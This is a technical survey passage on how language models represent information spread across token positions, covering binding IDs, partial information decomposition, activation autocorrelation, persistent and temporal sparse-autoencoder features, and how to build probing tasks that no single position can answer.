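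Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model attaches a tag to each name and each country, with matching tags for members of the same pair. They called the tags *binding IDs*. In their account, the tag is a vector added to the code for the word. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the activations are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

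Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the tags directly, but they could estimate the difference between two of them. They averaged the activations at the second country over 500 samples, did the same for the first country, and subtracted. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags, so that the model answers as if Alice lived in Thailand. They ran this test on LLaMA-30b and scored how often its answers matched the original text:

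| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the vectors' specific directions.

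The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, and accuracy fell close to chance (0.33). They then added tags estimated from the same task or a different one. Tags from the same task restored accuracy to 0.88. Tags from a version that lists all the names before all the countries raised it to 0.87, those from a task about favourite foods to 0.80, and those from one about coloured shapes to 0.71. Tags from a task with sentence-long biographies raised it to only 0.47.

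Another experiment altered the model's position information so that the two names appeared to trade places, and the answers hardly changed. This distinguishes the relation from an ordered pattern, because once the tags are in place, the model matches names to countries by tag, wherever the activations appear to be.

This kind of code is difficult for a probe. Suppose researchers pick one name and one country from the text at random, and the label is whether they belong together. The label is "yes" exactly when the tags match, which is the opposite of the "exactly one" label in the two-bit example. A linear probe that can use only the tags fails for the same reason. It would need products of the activations' entries. Attention computes its scores from such products, and Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the tags.

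Their interventions changed the activations at all layers at once, so the experiments show which positions matter but not at which layer. They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where they gave a different model the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They replaced the activations at `ative` and the following whitespace with those from a text where the letters were swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice, even though those two tokens are identical in both texts. Here the model had stored the pairing of letter and label at the end of the option, where a per-token method could find it.

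### What later work changed

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) recounts the first revision, Dai and colleagues' 2024 finding that the tags largely encode order of mention. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a small subspace of the activations marks the cup as first and the bowl as second, and changing the activations within that subspace changes which colour the model pairs with each object.

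Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order isn't enough when the list is long. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using pairs of texts in which different mechanisms predict different answers. In their example, the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. They run the model on both texts and replace the activation at the last position of the first with the one from the second. The model's answer then depends on what that activation encodes:

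| Mechanism | What the copied activation encodes | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "pie", as a direct pointer | pie |

With 20 groups in the text, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of gemma-2-2b-it's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A model of the process that combined all three matched gemma-2-2b-it's next-token distributions with 95% agreement. So the experiments with two or three pairs had identified only one of the mechanisms involved.

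Later papers mostly extend these findings. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates separate order and lexical subspaces in the vectors that attention heads compare. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes that much of the earlier evidence comes from very short texts with one relation per entity, and instead describes a grid-like code with a cell for each combination of entity and relation. For the multiple-choice exception, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes heads that promote an answer letter according to its position in the letter order. This is closer to an ordering tag, though Feng and Steinhardt's task was unusual in putting the options before the question.

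Causal attention limits where the pairing can be stored. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at `Tim` can't contain `tea` because `tea` comes later. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) adds that the earlier position can still hold an address that a later position associates with the value. The `Tim` position may therefore help the model retrieve the answer even if a probe fails to find `tea` there.

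Later positions don't have this limitation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, write that models gather information about a whole group at its last member, so the activation at `tea` may already reveal Tim. After a question, the information needed for the answer also reaches the final position, at layers 16 to 18 of 26 in gemma-2-2b-it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes information moving from the entities' positions in intermediate layers to the final token.

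Karvonen and colleagues trained their Gemma-2-2B SAEs on layer 12, before this transfer happens. A task about pairings could therefore require several positions at layer 12 but only one at layer 18. Researchers would first have to check that the pairing can't already be read from the last word of each pair.

### Joint-only information and partial information decomposition

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) gives an example with two witnesses to a theft. Both say that the thief was a man. One adds that he wore glasses, and the other that he wore a striped shirt. The two accounts together identify the thief, but neither does so alone.

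Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced *partial information decomposition* to separate these contributions. For two positions $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a label $Y$, it divides the information about the label into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either position. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information $S$ is available only from the two together. The parts must satisfy

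$$I(Y;X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = R + U_2$$

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

That is three equations for four unknowns. Ordinary information theory fixes the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either:

$$S - R = I(Y;X_1,X_2) - I(Y;X_1) - I(Y;X_2)$$

If no part may be negative, this is sometimes enough to determine $R$ and $S$. When both positions encode the same fair bit and the label is that bit, the only solution is $R = 1$ and $S = 0$. When the label is "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", the only solution is $R = 0$ and $S = 1$. But when the label is "$a$ and $b$", there is no unique solution. Each position gives 0.31 bits and the pair gives 0.81, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits, but redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31, and synergy from 0.19 to 0.50.

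To settle such cases, Williams and Beer define redundancy separately. For each value of the label, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two positions provide about it, and then average over the values:

$$R = \sum_y p(y)\, \min_i\, I(Y{=}y;\, X_i)$$

For "$a$ and $b$" this gives the largest possible values, 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy.

The label can also record both bits, as in a task with four classes, one for each combination of $a$ and $b$. Each position then supplies one of two independent bits. Their definition still gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy (joint-only information), because it compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticized the measure and proposed a geometric alternative, which gives one unique bit from each position and no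 redundancy or synergy.

This dispute is still open. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus, partly because several reasonable-seeming properties are incompatible. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, give an explicit formula for two sources, but they also prove that with more than three sources, no decomposition of this type can be consistent for every subset. Most windows contain more than three positions. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 18 for three positions to 166 for four.

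The decomposition also matches the four kinds only partly. Joint-only information corresponds to synergy, and so does a relation when neither position is informative alone. Persistence implies redundancy, but two fully redundant positions can encode French along different directions, so a probe trained at one would fail at the other. The decomposition can't show this difference because it depends only on what can be inferred about the label from the activations.

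Ordered patterns have no counterpart in the decomposition, since renumbering the positions leaves redundancy and synergy unchanged. For example, the labels "the first word is *living* and the second is *room*" and "both clauses contain a negation" have identical decompositions if their underlying bits are equally common and independent. But swapping the contents of the two positions can change the first label and never changes the second, so distinguishing them requires a test that changes the order.

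For activations, another obstacle is that the Shannon synergy between an earlier position and the last one is zero at the final layer. Synergy plus the earlier position's unique information equals what that position adds once the last one is known, and at the final layer it adds no Shannon information. A useful decomposition therefore has to measure usable information. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* compares a language model's predictions when it can attend to neither of two earlier stretches of text, to each alone, or to both. This measures what the stretches contribute to the prediction, not what a probe could read from their activations.

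Joint-only information can also end up at a single position, as the grandparent symbol does in the artificial sentences of Cagnetta and Acevedo. If a model infers the thief's identity, some position after the second witness's account could also encode it. Researchers who probe layer by layer to find where that happens would be safer reporting the scores of the two single-position probes and the joint probe than a single figure for synergy, because the scores don't depend on how redundancy is defined.

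## Measuring structure across token positions without labels

A probe can find only structure that someone has thought to label. With only a model and some text, researchers can also measure how strongly activations at different positions depend on each other, over what distances and at which layers. These measurements can suggest a layer and window length for a labelled task, but most of them mainly reflect persistence.

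### Autocorrelation as a count of shared features

Autocorrelation compares a signal with a shifted copy of itself. For the activations $\phi$ of layer $\ell$ in a text that ends at position $T$, Cagnetta and Acevedo define it at lag $\tau$ as

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big]$$

They first standardise the activations. At each position they subtract the average activation over many texts, then rescale so that the average squared length is 1. This makes $c(0) = 1$, and two unrelated activations give an average of 0. Without the subtraction, anything that all texts have in common at a position would count as correlation.

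The definition is easiest to understand for the tokens themselves. Represent each token as a vector with a 1 in its own slot and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a match. Subtracting the means removes the matches expected by chance:

$$P(X_{T-\tau} = X_T) - \sum_i P(X = i)^2$$

If activations are sums of feature directions, the same calculation measures how much more often two positions share features than they would by chance, giving more weight to stronger features.

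Suppose a text's topic accounts for 20% of the activation variance, and everything else changes independently from token to token. If the topic never changes within a text, $c(\tau)$ is 0.2 at every lag. If instead each token has a 10% chance of starting a new, randomly chosen topic, then $c(\tau) = 0.2 \times 0.9^{\tau}$, which is 0.18 at lag 1 and about 0.02 at lag 20.

To get one number per layer, Cagnetta and Acevedo add up the values over all lags:

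$$\chi_\ell = \sum_\tau c_\ell(\tau)$$

In the second example, the sum over lags from 1 upwards is $0.2 \times 0.9 / 0.1 = 1.8$. A component with 60% of the variance and a 25% chance of changing at each token also gives $0.6 \times 0.75 / 0.25 = 1.8$. The sum can therefore be the same for a weak feature that lasts a long time and a strong one that soon ends, although their full curves differ.

### A staircase from known hidden symbols

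Cagnetta and Acevedo tested this interpretation on their artificial 32-token sentences, where they know every hidden symbol. The Random Hierarchy Model generates these sentences, using 32 possible symbols at each level of the tree and eight rules for expanding each symbol into a pair. The network never receives the last token as input, so they measured lags backwards from position 31.

A hidden symbol is fully determined only once its last token has appeared. If the network then keeps the symbol's code until position 31, the code should add to the autocorrelation up to a definite lag:

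| Tokens the symbol covers | First position that determines it | Largest lag from position 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | 30 | 1 |
| 25–28 | 28 | 3 |
| 17–24 | 24 | 7 |

The measured curve steps down in these places. In layer 4, it falls by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

They could also calculate how much autocorrelation the fitted codes should produce. In layer 4, the codes of all symbols together account for about 55–95% of the measured value, depending on the lag. The three symbols in the table account for 32–52% at lags 1 to 3 and 74–83% at lags 4 to 7. Most of the shortfall at short lags comes from parts of the activation that depend on several symbols at once, which a sum of one contribution per symbol can't describe.

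Even a faint code can account for most of the autocorrelation. In layer 4, the symbol for tokens 17–24 accounts for 52% of the variance at position 24 but only 1.3% at position 31. A code with variance shares $a$ and $b$ at two positions can add at most $\sqrt{ab}$ to the autocorrelation between them, which here is $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.013} \approx 0.08$. Little else persists over that distance, so what remains of the symbol's code produces most of the autocorrelation at lags 4 to 7.

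Some of the autocorrelation has other causes. In layer 2, most of the very small autocorrelation at lags 2 and 3 comes from pairs of different symbols that are correlated and have overlapping codes. In layer 5, which largely encodes predictions about upcoming tokens, the fitted codes no longer explain the curve. At lag 1, they predict 2.6 times the measured value.

During training, the steps in layer 4 appear one at a time, each a stage after the loss indicates that the network has learned the corresponding level of the tree. But autocorrelation is positive even before training. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so it adds nearly the same average of the context at many positions, and the autocorrelation has the same positive value at every lag (0.066 in layer 4). A positive value alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about the text. The steps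 are better evidence, though they come from one grammar and one training run.

### Pretrained models and the shuffle control

Natural text has no known tree, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE features as stand-ins for the hidden symbols. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on text from Wikipedia and The Pile, a large mixed corpus. In all five models, the summed autocorrelation rises roughly steadily with depth. Autocorrelation disappears within a few tokens in the earliest layers, while in the deepest it has a flat tail that extends over the whole text.

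The persistence of a feature can be defined as the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. Calculated for the 1,000 most active features in each layer, persistence tends to rise with depth, then flattens or falls slightly in the last quarter of the network. Across the layers of each model, the correlation between median persistence and summed autocorrelation ranges from 0.50 to 0.93.

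Flickering features make these persistence figures too low. For a typical feature, 5–11% of active stretches are followed by exactly one token where the feature is inactive and then another active stretch. Merging such pairs raises a layer's average persistence by 10–44%, but leaves the trend with depth much the same.

A more serious concern is that features in deeper layers might simply be active more often. A feature that is active independently at a fraction $f$ of tokens has runs of average length $1/(1-f)$, so frequent features have longer runs by chance. They can also raise the autocorrelation regardless of token order.

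The shuffle control tests for this by randomly permuting the positions within each text. Every feature stays active on the same number of tokens, but the order is gone. Let $m$ be the average activation of a text of $T$ tokens, and $\delta_t = \phi_t - m$ the deviation at position $t$. After shuffling, the expected dot product between any two positions is

$$\frac{1}{T(T-1)} \sum_{s \neq t} \phi_s \cdot \phi_t \;=\; \lVert m \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{T-1} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2$$

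The right-hand side doesn't depend on the lag, and its second term is small for long texts, so the shuffled curve should be flat at about $\lVert m \rVert^2$.

In Gemma 2 2B, the line is higher in deeper layers, and subtracting $m$ from the original activations removes the flat tail, so the tail grows because of what all tokens in a text share on average. With $m$ removed, the summed autocorrelation still rises over the first half of the network but then roughly levels off.

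In the original order, by contrast, average persistence in Gemma 2 2B rises from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8. After shuffling, it stays between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer. Frequency therefore can't explain most of the increase. Still, an average of 1.8 tokens shows that most of these features stay active only briefly, even in deep layers.

Shuffling can distinguish effects of order from effects of frequency, but not real structure from artefacts. If the topic stays the same throughout a text, its representation lies entirely in $m$, so shuffling preserves its contribution and subtracting $m$ removes it. The same would happen to a French feature that is active on every token of a French text, even though that feature clearly persists across positions. For this reason, Cagnetta and Acevedo treat the shared part as something that may be meaningful.

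Their paper also describes an experiment by Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), who replaced tokens and measured how far the effects reached. A token's influence fell off exponentially over a short range in early layers and followed a slower power law in deeper layers. Because the experiment changes the input, it shows how far information travels, which a correlation alone can't show.

### Removing one feature from the autocorrelation

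To connect the autocorrelation to particular features, Cagnetta and Acevedo took stretches of text in which a persistent SAE feature stays active. They removed the component along the feature's direction from every activation in the stretch except the last, then measured how much the average dot product between those activations and the last one fell. They used 500 long stretches per model and corpus, with activations from the deepest layer that had an available SAE.

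The table gives the percentage reductions for The Pile and Wikipedia text, in that order.

| Model | One persistent feature | That feature and two other persistent ones | One active but non-persistent feature | All active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 / 3.2 | 7.5 / 5.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2 / 3.0 | 6.2 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 53.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2 / 13.3 | 18.0 / 24.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 43.7 / 60.4 |
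| Llama-3-8B | 4.4 / 4.2 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 68.1 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 / 7.3 | 20.3 / 10.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 65.8 / 67.6 |

A 3–13% reduction is large for one direction among hundreds or thousands. Removing all active features leaves roughly a third to a half of the autocorrelation, partly because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly.

The comparison with non-persistent features is less decisive than it looks. With $d$ as the feature's direction (scaled to length 1) and $e$ as the last position of the stretch, removing the feature at position $t$ changes the dot product by exactly

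$$-(\phi_t \cdot d)(\phi_e \cdot d)$$

The persistent feature is active at both positions by definition, so both factors will usually be positive. The comparison feature is active at the start of the stretch but doesn't stay active, so much of the difference follows from how the experiment selects the features. The comparison feature is also weaker: in Gemma 2 9B, when both features are active, it accounts for a median of 0.29% of the activation's squared length, compared with 1.2% for the persistent feature. The experiment measures how much of the autocorrelation lies along a direction, but it doesn't rerun the model, so it can't show whether later layers use that direction.

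They also moved the reference position to just after the feature switches off. In Gemma 2 2B the reduction falls to about 0.5%. In Pythia-160M it is still 8%, so the activation must keep a component along the feature's direction after the feature has switched off in the SAE.

### What remains after a feature fires

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this remaining component for individual features. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the component of the raw activation at position $t$ along the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j^{(t)}$ the feature's strength there. Their measure of persistence is

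$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

If the component is normally 1, rises to 5 when the feature fires, and is on average 2 at the position 16 tokens later, then $R_j(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$. A value of 1 means the whole increase is still there, and 0 means the component is back to normal.

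They applied this to standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at lags from 1 to 512 tokens. For comparison, they built texts by joining sentences from different documents so that neighbouring sentences never came from the same one. This breaks the continuity of the document but, unlike shuffling tokens, keeps each sentence intact.

In natural documents, persistence decays roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$. In the spliced texts it decays much faster, with an exponent between 0.87 and 0.92. If these power laws held exactly, persistence at lag 64 would be about 26% of its lag-1 value in a natural document, but only about 2% in a spliced text. In natural documents, persistence is still clearly above zero at lag 512.

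The splicing control supports the claim that document-level context causes much of the long tail. It doesn't show that the model holds one code continuously, because $R_j$ also counts occasions when the feature fires again. An article about muscle cars will mention cars repeatedly, which keeps the component high on average even if the component drops to normal between mentions.

Luo and colleagues then asked whether earlier features help to reconstruct later activations. They took the SAE's reconstruction at position $t$ and added a weighted copy of the feature strengths from $\tau$ tokens earlier:

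$$\hat{x}_{\text{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_D\big(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)}\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's own weight, which they fitted on 200 documents and tested on another 100. Features from the true context reduced the error a little:

| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% at lag 32 |
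| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% at lag 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, both SAEs | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at lag 16 |

Features from the spliced texts made the reconstruction very slightly worse, so the gain depends on the right context. Between 76% and 91% of the fitted lag-1 weights were positive, so for most features, higher activation at one token predicts higher activation of the same feature at the next.

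Neighbouring activations can depend substantially on each other even when the gain is below 1%, because the SAE has already encoded the current activation and an earlier feature can only help with what the SAE missed. For example, if a French feature turns off for one token, its strength at the previous token can restore the missing component. The correction also can't use one feature to predict a different one, so the direction for `pat` can't help reconstruct the direction for `rolling`.

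### How much earlier activations explain

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues measured the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B rather than SAE features. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, roughly the number of independent ways activations vary across texts. This dimension rose steadily with position, but it stayed almost constant in an artificial comparison signal whose statistics don't depend on position.

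This rise supports their objection that standard SAEs are designed for the same number of active features early and late in a text. It isn't evidence for multi-token features, because each estimate uses activations from one position at a time. A model that gradually accumulates contextual features, all readable at the current position, would produce the same rise.

They also found that the autocorrelation at a given lag differs noticeably between early and late positions. A curve measured backwards from the end of a text may therefore not describe its beginning, and two studies can get different curves from the same model just by choosing different reference positions.

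Lubana and colleagues also project an activation onto the space spanned by all the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, the projection captures up to 80% of the activation's variance. But each activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so even 500 random directions would capture about $500/2304 \approx 22\%$ of a vector's squared length on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers, the figure is about 12%. They therefore include a random-direction baseline, and the amount captured above it is more informative than the total.

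Even that amount shows only that the current activation contains few directions that haven't already appeared in the text. It isn't a prediction in the usual sense, because the projection uses the current activation to find the best combination of earlier ones. A prediction would have to set the weights using the earlier activations alone, and would usually explain less.

### From frequency bands to smooth features

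An early method separated slow from fast information before SAEs were in use. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) treated each neuron in BERT, a language model whose attention runs in both directions, as a signal over token positions. They split the signal into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, as audio software splits sound. For a neuron with values $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the amount of frequency $k$ is proportional to

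$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \cos\left(\frac{\pi k (t - \tfrac{1}{2})}{T}\right)$$

A discrete cosine transform of a neuron's activations across token positions gives one coefficient for each frequency $k$. The coefficient at $k = 0$ is the sum over positions, while a high $k$ corresponds to rapid changes from token to token. "Language Through a Prism" kept one band of frequencies, converted it back into activations and trained probes on the result. High frequencies worked best for parts of speech, middle frequencies for the role of an utterance in a dialogue, and low frequencies for topics.

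A signal's frequency spectrum and its autocorrelation contain the same information if the signal's statistics don't change with position, but Lubana and colleagues' results suggest that language model activations don't meet this condition. Keeping only low frequencies averages activations across positions, which can make a topic easier to read by removing noise. In a model with causal attention, it would also give the filtered activation at position 5 information from position 500, which the model doesn't have at position 5.

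A frequency band can't identify the feature responsible for a slow change. More recent methods replace fixed bands with learned features. Some train certain features to change slowly, and others learn a separate timescale for each feature. Researchers then need a way to check that the features actually change slowly.

Bhalla and colleagues score features by their smoothness. For a text with $n'$ active features, they calculate

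$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'} \sum_{i=1}^{n'} \max_t \frac{\lvert f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1}) \rvert}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert_2}$$

and average the result over texts. Each feature counts by its largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to how far the activation itself moves. A lower score means smoother features. The results for Gemma 2 2B were as follows, where the first group contains 20% of the features:

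| Dictionary | All features | First group (high-level) | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.13 | – | – |

The high-level features of the Temporal SAE are smoother than the matching Matryoshka features (0.10 versus 0.15). Over all features, however, the three dictionaries are almost equally smooth, so the Temporal SAE mainly changes which group contains the smooth features.

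The lower score is also weak evidence that the high-level features capture meaning or context. The Temporal SAE's training loss rewards high-level features for being similar at adjacent tokens, and the smoothness score measures how much features change between adjacent tokens, so a low score mostly confirms that training had its intended effect. Features that change slowly without corresponding to anything in the text would score just as well, and a feature with the same strength everywhere would get a perfect 0.

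Two dictionaries can have the same smoothness score yet make quite different information easy to read. Bhalla and colleagues trained a version of their dictionary for Pythia-160M that compares each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. The smoothness of the high-level features didn't change, but with five features, the probe score for which question a token came from rose by 0.11 and the score for parts of speech fell by 0.10.

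Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and reproduced the Gemma-2-2B scores of 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level features. In Pythia-160M the order reversed, with high-level features scoring 0.18 and low-level features 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17.

The same problem affects the slow features of Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE, which keeps a running average of each feature's strength. If the average gives 90% of the weight to its previous value, a jump of 10 in the feature moves the average by only 1. On Gemma-2-2B, these averages have an excellent smoothness score of 0.03, but the same features score 0.26 before averaging, worse than any dictionary in the table. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness is partly built in.

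Their measure $R_j$ is a somewhat more independent check because it uses the raw activations. Features with longer learned timescales had more persistent components, while the Temporal SAE's two groups weren't clearly separated. But the Persistent SAE learns a long timescale when carrying a feature forward helps reconstruct later activations, so even this test is fairly close to its training objective. Results on a labelled task that neither method was trained on would be stronger evidence.

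### Which kinds of structure these measures detect

Almost all of these measures respond to persistence and little else:

| Measure | Persistence | Ordered pattern | Relation | Joint-only information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | If the direction stays the same | Only if the codes overlap | No | No |
| Run length of SAE features | If the same feature stays active | No | No | No |
| Component left after a feature fires | If the direction stays the same | Only if the codes overlap | No | No |
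| Reconstruction gain from past features | If the SAE missed part of it | Only if the codes overlap | No | No |
| Projection onto earlier activations | If the direction has appeared before | Only if the codes overlap | No | No |
| Smoothness | If the same feature stays active | No | No | No |
| Frequency bands | Mostly in the low band | As rapid change, without identifying the pattern | No | No |

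The table omits intrinsic dimension because it describes each position separately, and the shuffle control because it is a check applied to other measures. Applying the control to autocorrelation can show that order matters, but only for codes that autocorrelation can detect.

The dependence on direction is a limitation because a model need not write the same information along the same direction at every position. Suppose a feature has a value $z$ that is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the model encodes it as $(z, 0)$ at one position and as $(0, z)$ at the next. Each activation fully determines the other, but their dot product is always zero, so the autocorrelation is zero too.

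Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing the autocorrelation with the full cross-covariance matrix, which contains the average product of every number in one activation with every number in the other:

$$C(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{T-\tau}\, \phi_T^{\top}\big], \qquad c(\tau) = \operatorname{tr} C(\tau)$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries, which pair each number with itself, and ignores the rest. In the example,

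$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the trace is 0 even though the matrix isn't. A singular value decomposition would find the connection. It lists pairs of directions, one for each position, with a number for how strongly they vary together. Here it returns a single pair, the first axis at the earlier position and the second axis at the later one, with strength 1. If the strengths add up to much more than the trace, much of the dependence between the positions involves codes that change direction.

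The matrix could also detect some ordered patterns. If a model encodes `pat` and `rolling` along unrelated directions, the two codes form such a pair at lag 1 because the tokens often occur together. A persistent code that changes direction could produce the same entries, so researchers would still have to find out what each direction encodes.

Estimating the matrix takes far more data than estimating its trace. For Gemma-2-2B, the matrix has about 5.3 million entries at each lag and layer, and random errors in them produce non-zero strengths even for unrelated activations. With 500 texts, noise alone could make the strengths add up to as much as 1, the maximum for standardised activations. One remedy is to find the pairs of directions on half of the texts and measure their strengths on the other half. Pairing activations from different texts would also give a baseline.

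Even perfect estimates would leave most relations undetected. Across many made-up texts, Alice lives in France as often as in Thailand, so the code for her name isn't correlated with the code for either country. Each text pairs her with one country, but averaging over texts removes that pairing.

Comparing every pair of positions can still miss joint-only information. In the two-bit example, the activations at positions 1 and 2 are independent, so any measure of dependence between them is zero. If a third position encodes only whether exactly one of the bits is 1, its activation is also independent of each of the other two. The dependence appears only when researchers examine all three together.

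## Building a task that no single position can answer

Measurements without labels mostly detect persistence, so a test for relations or joint-only information needs a labelled task. Researchers can build one in five steps:

1. Decide which kind of structure the task should test: persistence, an ordered pattern, a relation or joint-only information.
2. Choose a label that concerns a span of text or a pair of positions, such as whether a person lives in a city.
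3. Balance the texts so that neither a word nor its place predicts the label.
4. At every layer, train one probe on each position and another on the whole window.
5. Keep the task only at layers where the cross-token gain is clearly above zero.

The last step ties the task to particular layers, since attention may make the same label readable at one position higher up.

### Names and cities

Suppose the label is whether Alice lives in Paris. Each text places two people in two cities, and the researchers write it in four versions:

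| Text | Does Alice live in Paris? |
|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. | Yes |
| Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in Paris. | Yes |
| Alice lives in Rome. Bob lives in Paris. | No |
| Bob lives in Paris. Alice lives in Rome. | No |

All four texts contain the same words, so neither the word counts nor the word at any single position gives the answer. If the text begins with "Alice", for example, the answer is yes in one version and no in another. With 40 names in place of Bob and 40 cities in place of Rome, there are 1,600 sets of four, or 6,400 texts. Every name and city should be a single token, so that each position has the same role in every text.

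The answer is yes when Alice and Paris both come first or both come second. This is the opposite of the "exactly one" label in the two-bit example, so the window probe again needs products of its inputs. A ten-token text in Gemma-2-2B has 23,040 numbers per layer and about 265 million products, far too many to fit on 6,400 texts. Reducing each activation to its 20 main directions of variation leaves about 20,000 products. The probe could also be a small neural network.

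The single-position probe also needs products, because one activation might encode both bits along separate directions, and a linear probe would fail on it. If only the window probe had products, the researchers would record a cross-token gain that came entirely from the stronger probe.

If researchers pick a different name and city from each text and ask whether they belong together, the label depends on the researchers' choice, which isn't in the text. A probe on the activation at `Paris` would have no information about which name they had picked, even if that activation fully encoded who lives there. A probe on both activations could therefore beat a probe on either one at every layer, for a reason unrelated to the model.

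### Measuring the gain

At layer $\ell$, let $t^*$ be the position whose probe does best on validation data. The gain compares test scores:

$$G_\ell = S_{\text{test}}(\text{window}_\ell) - S_{\text{test}}(h_{\ell,t^*}), \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t S_{\text{val}}(h_{\ell,t})$$

Choosing the position on the test data would make the single-position score too high. If 100 positions all have a true accuracy of 50% and the test set has 400 texts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the 100 will be around 56% if their errors are independent. Choosing the position on validation data avoids this, although a small validation set may lead to a poor choice and overstate the gain.

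Both probes answer the same test texts, so the gain in accuracy depends only on the texts where one is right and the other wrong. If the window probe alone is right on a fraction $b$ of $n$ texts, and the single-position probe alone on a fraction $c$, then

$$G = b - c, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 0.30$, $c = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the gain is 25 points, with a 95% interval of ±3.3 points. The formula is meant for independent texts, and the four versions in a set are not independent, so a bootstrap is safer. The researchers draw whole sets at random with replacement, recompute the gain, repeat this about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

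Some layers may pass by luck. If none of a model's 26 layers has a real gain, an average of 0.65 of them will still have a 95% interval entirely above zero. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum gain in advance, perhaps five points, and to retest the layers that pass on new texts.

### What the checks rule out

| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Probe on the identity of the token at one position | A single word gives the label away |
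| Probe on the mean activation of the window | The gain comes from averaging noisy copies of the label |
| Window shuffled differently for each text | The label depends on which words occur, whatever their order |
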